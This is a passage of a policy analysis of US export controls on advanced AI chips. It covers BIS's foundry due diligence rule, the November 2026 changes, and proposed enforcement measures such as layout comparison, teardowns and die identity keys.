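BIS published a correction to the rule in February 2025. The presumption settles only how a foundry must classify a chip. The worldwide licence requirement for that class of chip came from a section of the EAR that the AI Diffusion Rule had rewritten a day before the foundry rule was published. This created a more serious problem in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule but did not say whether foundries still needed those licences.

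The question became public after BIS issued its guidance on Chinese-owned buyers on 31 May 2026. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in a June policy brief that the guidance did not mention due diligence by chip producers. On 8 June Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to directly address Chinese firms' use of subsidiaries to order custom chips. In a letter quoted by the Miami Herald, they wrote that the gap would otherwise "substantially undermine" every other restriction on China's access to computing power.

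BIS published an FAQ on 17 June that again did not mention foundries. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the file's original name began with "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry due diligence rule. This suggests that officials had considered covering foundries, but a file name is weak evidence of what an earlier draft contained. Warren also cited a 23 June Politico report headlined "Commerce nixed tighter China guidance for chipmakers".

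The Commerce Department's clearest public position before November came in testimony on 14 July by Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. According to Warren, Kessler said that a chip maker supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate the controls, but did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. His answer was correct, since the separate requirement for companies with a Chinese parent dates from 2023. But a foundry does not know that a well-disguised front company is Chinese, and the worldwide requirement was useful because it applied even then.

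John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to Kessler on 6 August. He warned that foundries could treat the rule as unenforced, or use the ambiguity as "cover against any future enforcement actions". He proposed that BIS either issue guidance confirming the worldwide requirement for foundries, or formally rescind the Diffusion Rule and write a separate requirement for foundries and packagers. He asked for a staff briefing by 31 August.

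Warren thought the Trump administration had already removed the rule's licence requirement. Moolenaar described only a risk, and wrote that foundries including TSMC had followed the rule as far as his committee knew. Neither letter identified a chip that had reached China through the gap, and Moolenaar asked BIS whether it had found any. Moolenaar's account fits the evidence better. TSMC in particular had a strong reason to keep complying, since it was still under investigation over Sophgo.

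### The November 2026 rule

BIS ended most of the uncertainty on 19 November 2026, when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption for foundries. It also made the presumption harder to rebut. According to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026), a low transistor count no longer helps designers that are based in, or have their ultimate parent in, a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, or designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can rebut the presumption only through approved or authorised status.

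According to the newspaper, the change targets Chinese-owned companies in South-East Asia that split a design into chips below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Transistor count no longer matters for the designers BIS trusts least, so they cannot avoid the rule by ordering smaller chips.

The rule may have left another gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the new licence requirements by destination and by the location of a buyer's parent company. Its summary of the rule confirms that the worldwide requirement was removed and mentions no separate requirement for foundries, which was Moolenaar's second proposal. On that reading, a foundry that can't rebut the presumption for a designer in Japan may still be able to ship the chips without a licence, unless it has "knowledge" that they are for a company with a Chinese parent. Morrison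 Foerster notes that BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips, so it could restore the requirement without first extending its authority.

### Comparing layouts

To make a chip, a foundry needs the design file, which shows the position of every layer and connection. The foundry could use software to compare each new file with the files of chips it has made before, especially chips for customers that were later barred. The January 2025 rule doesn't require this comparison.

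The software would have to compare parts of designs rather than whole designs. Sophgo's die was not an exact copy of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had also made, but its repeated computing cores might have matched. Many designers license the same standard parts, such as Arm processor cores, so the software would need to ignore those to avoid flagging unrelated designs.

Contracts can keep a foundry from analysing design files, though BIS could make consent to a design comparison a condition of rebutting the presumption. Comparing designs could also damage customers' trust, because Apple, Nvidia and AMD all send their designs to TSMC on the understanding that it keeps them separate. Limiting the comparison to the designs of barred firms would reduce that concern.

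Layout comparison would be most useful against a barred firm that reuses its old designs through an intermediary. It would miss a new design, or one that another foundry had previously made. Huawei has had to design for Chinese foundries since 2020, so TSMC's archive becomes less useful every year.

### Routine teardowns

The teardown that exposed the TSMC die in the Ascend 910B came after Sophgo had received most or all of its order. BIS could pay a laboratory to examine several samples of each new Chinese AI processor as soon as it goes on sale. If Sophgo's deliveries were steady, each month of earlier detection would have kept about 130,000 dies from Huawei, enough for 65,000 of its 910C processors.

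The laboratory would not need many samples. If one in five processors of a model contained dies from a foreign foundry, ten samples picked at random would include at least one of them 89% of the time:

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

TSMC can use a photograph of a die it made to search its records for the order and identify the customer, which a teardown alone cannot do. Teardowns would also deter proxies, because a barred firm would have to assume that its supplier would be exposed soon after the product's release.

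The method works only on processors that a laboratory can buy. Huawei sells Ascend processors to many companies, so laboratories can get samples, but a chip made for the military might never reach the market. To cover such chips, BIS could require approved packagers to keep a few finished samples of every advanced product and give them to an inspector on request. The inspector could open one, count the dies and see whether the packager's attestation was true.

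### Requiring an identity key at the foundry

Foundries could also refuse to make an advanced AI chip unless it contained a secret key for attestation. BIS explained that it makes foundries file the quarterly reports because only a few companies can make these chips, while the designers and packagers they work with are far more numerous. Foundries are a good place for a key requirement for the same reason, since it would reach every designer that uses them.

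During testing, each die could generate a key pair, keep the secret key and send the public key to the tester, which would add it to a register. The packager would then report which dies went into which processor. This would make a false declaration much riskier, because anyone who later ran attestation on a finished processor would find two registered dies where the packager had declared one.

The requirement would have done little to stop Sophgo, because Huawei controlled everything around the die, including the software, and could have left the key unused. A die that computes only with a valid licence would be a stronger obstacle, but the foundry would have to verify that the licence circuit controls the rest of the chip. The stand-in's engineers design the chip, so they could connect the circuit in a way that has no effect. Checking for this would require analysing the design file in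 detail, which is harder than comparing it with an old one.

An identity key is therefore more useful for chips from honest designers whose products may later be diverted. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have one, so the main gain would come from designers that would not otherwise include one. The Chip Security Act, as it stands, would not require an identity key.

### Costs to honest designers

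BIS estimated in January 2025 that the rule would lead to 375 more licence applications a year, at about half an hour each, and 1,704 other submissions taking 385 hours in total. The combined 570 or so hours is trivial for the industry, but the estimate covers only the time spent completing forms, not legal advice, production delays, or orders that a foundry declines because a small customer isn't worth the trouble.

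The burden falls mostly on small companies. All 33 designers on the first approved list are established firms, and about four-fifths are American. A start-up making a network chip with 8 billion transistors could previously rely on the transistor count, and Electronic Times reports that small designers were the main users of that route. If the start-up is in Singapore, it now has to get onto the list or obtain a licence, even though its chip has little to do with AI. The newspaper also reports concern about lost business at Samsung's foundry and South Korea's packaging companies, six of which are on the approved list.

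The November change affects Chinese designers most, including those with no connection to AI or the military. They can't become approved or authorised designers, and a low transistor count no longer clears their chips. An ordinary phone processor made at 7 nanometres therefore appears to need a licence, and TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers after BIS announced the rule. BIS could reduce this burden by again clearing Chinese chips well below the old transistor limit, perhaps those under 10 billion transistors, if the foundry packaged them itself. A stand-in could still order small AI chips, but it would need many more of them to replace one Ascend processor.

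The Semiconductor Industry Association used part of its March 2025 comments, cited as SIA (2025), to put questions to BIS about the foundry provisions.

### Chinese foundries

These checks depend on a foundry that fears losing American tools, customers or export rights. China's SMIC makes Huawei's newer AI chips and has no reason to ask BIS for permission to supply a Chinese customer. In an April policy brief, FDD (2026) noted reports that Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, was in line to take over some of SMIC's contracts to make AI chips for Huawei. Neither Hua Hong nor its affiliate Huali was under trade sanctions at the time.

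Screening at the packaging stage has a similar limit. Tongfu, a Chinese packaging company, holds a permanent licence to use AMD's packaging technology for any customer at its plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*. Tongfu is not on the approved list, so its attestation cannot clear a die from TSMC, but the list does not affect dies from SMIC.

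The United States can still slow Chinese foundries by restricting the equipment they buy. The Commerce Department has told at least one American manufacturer to stop supplying a Hua Hong facility. Better screening at TSMC and Samsung makes those equipment controls matter more, because a Chinese designer that can't order abroad has to rely on what Chinese factories can make.
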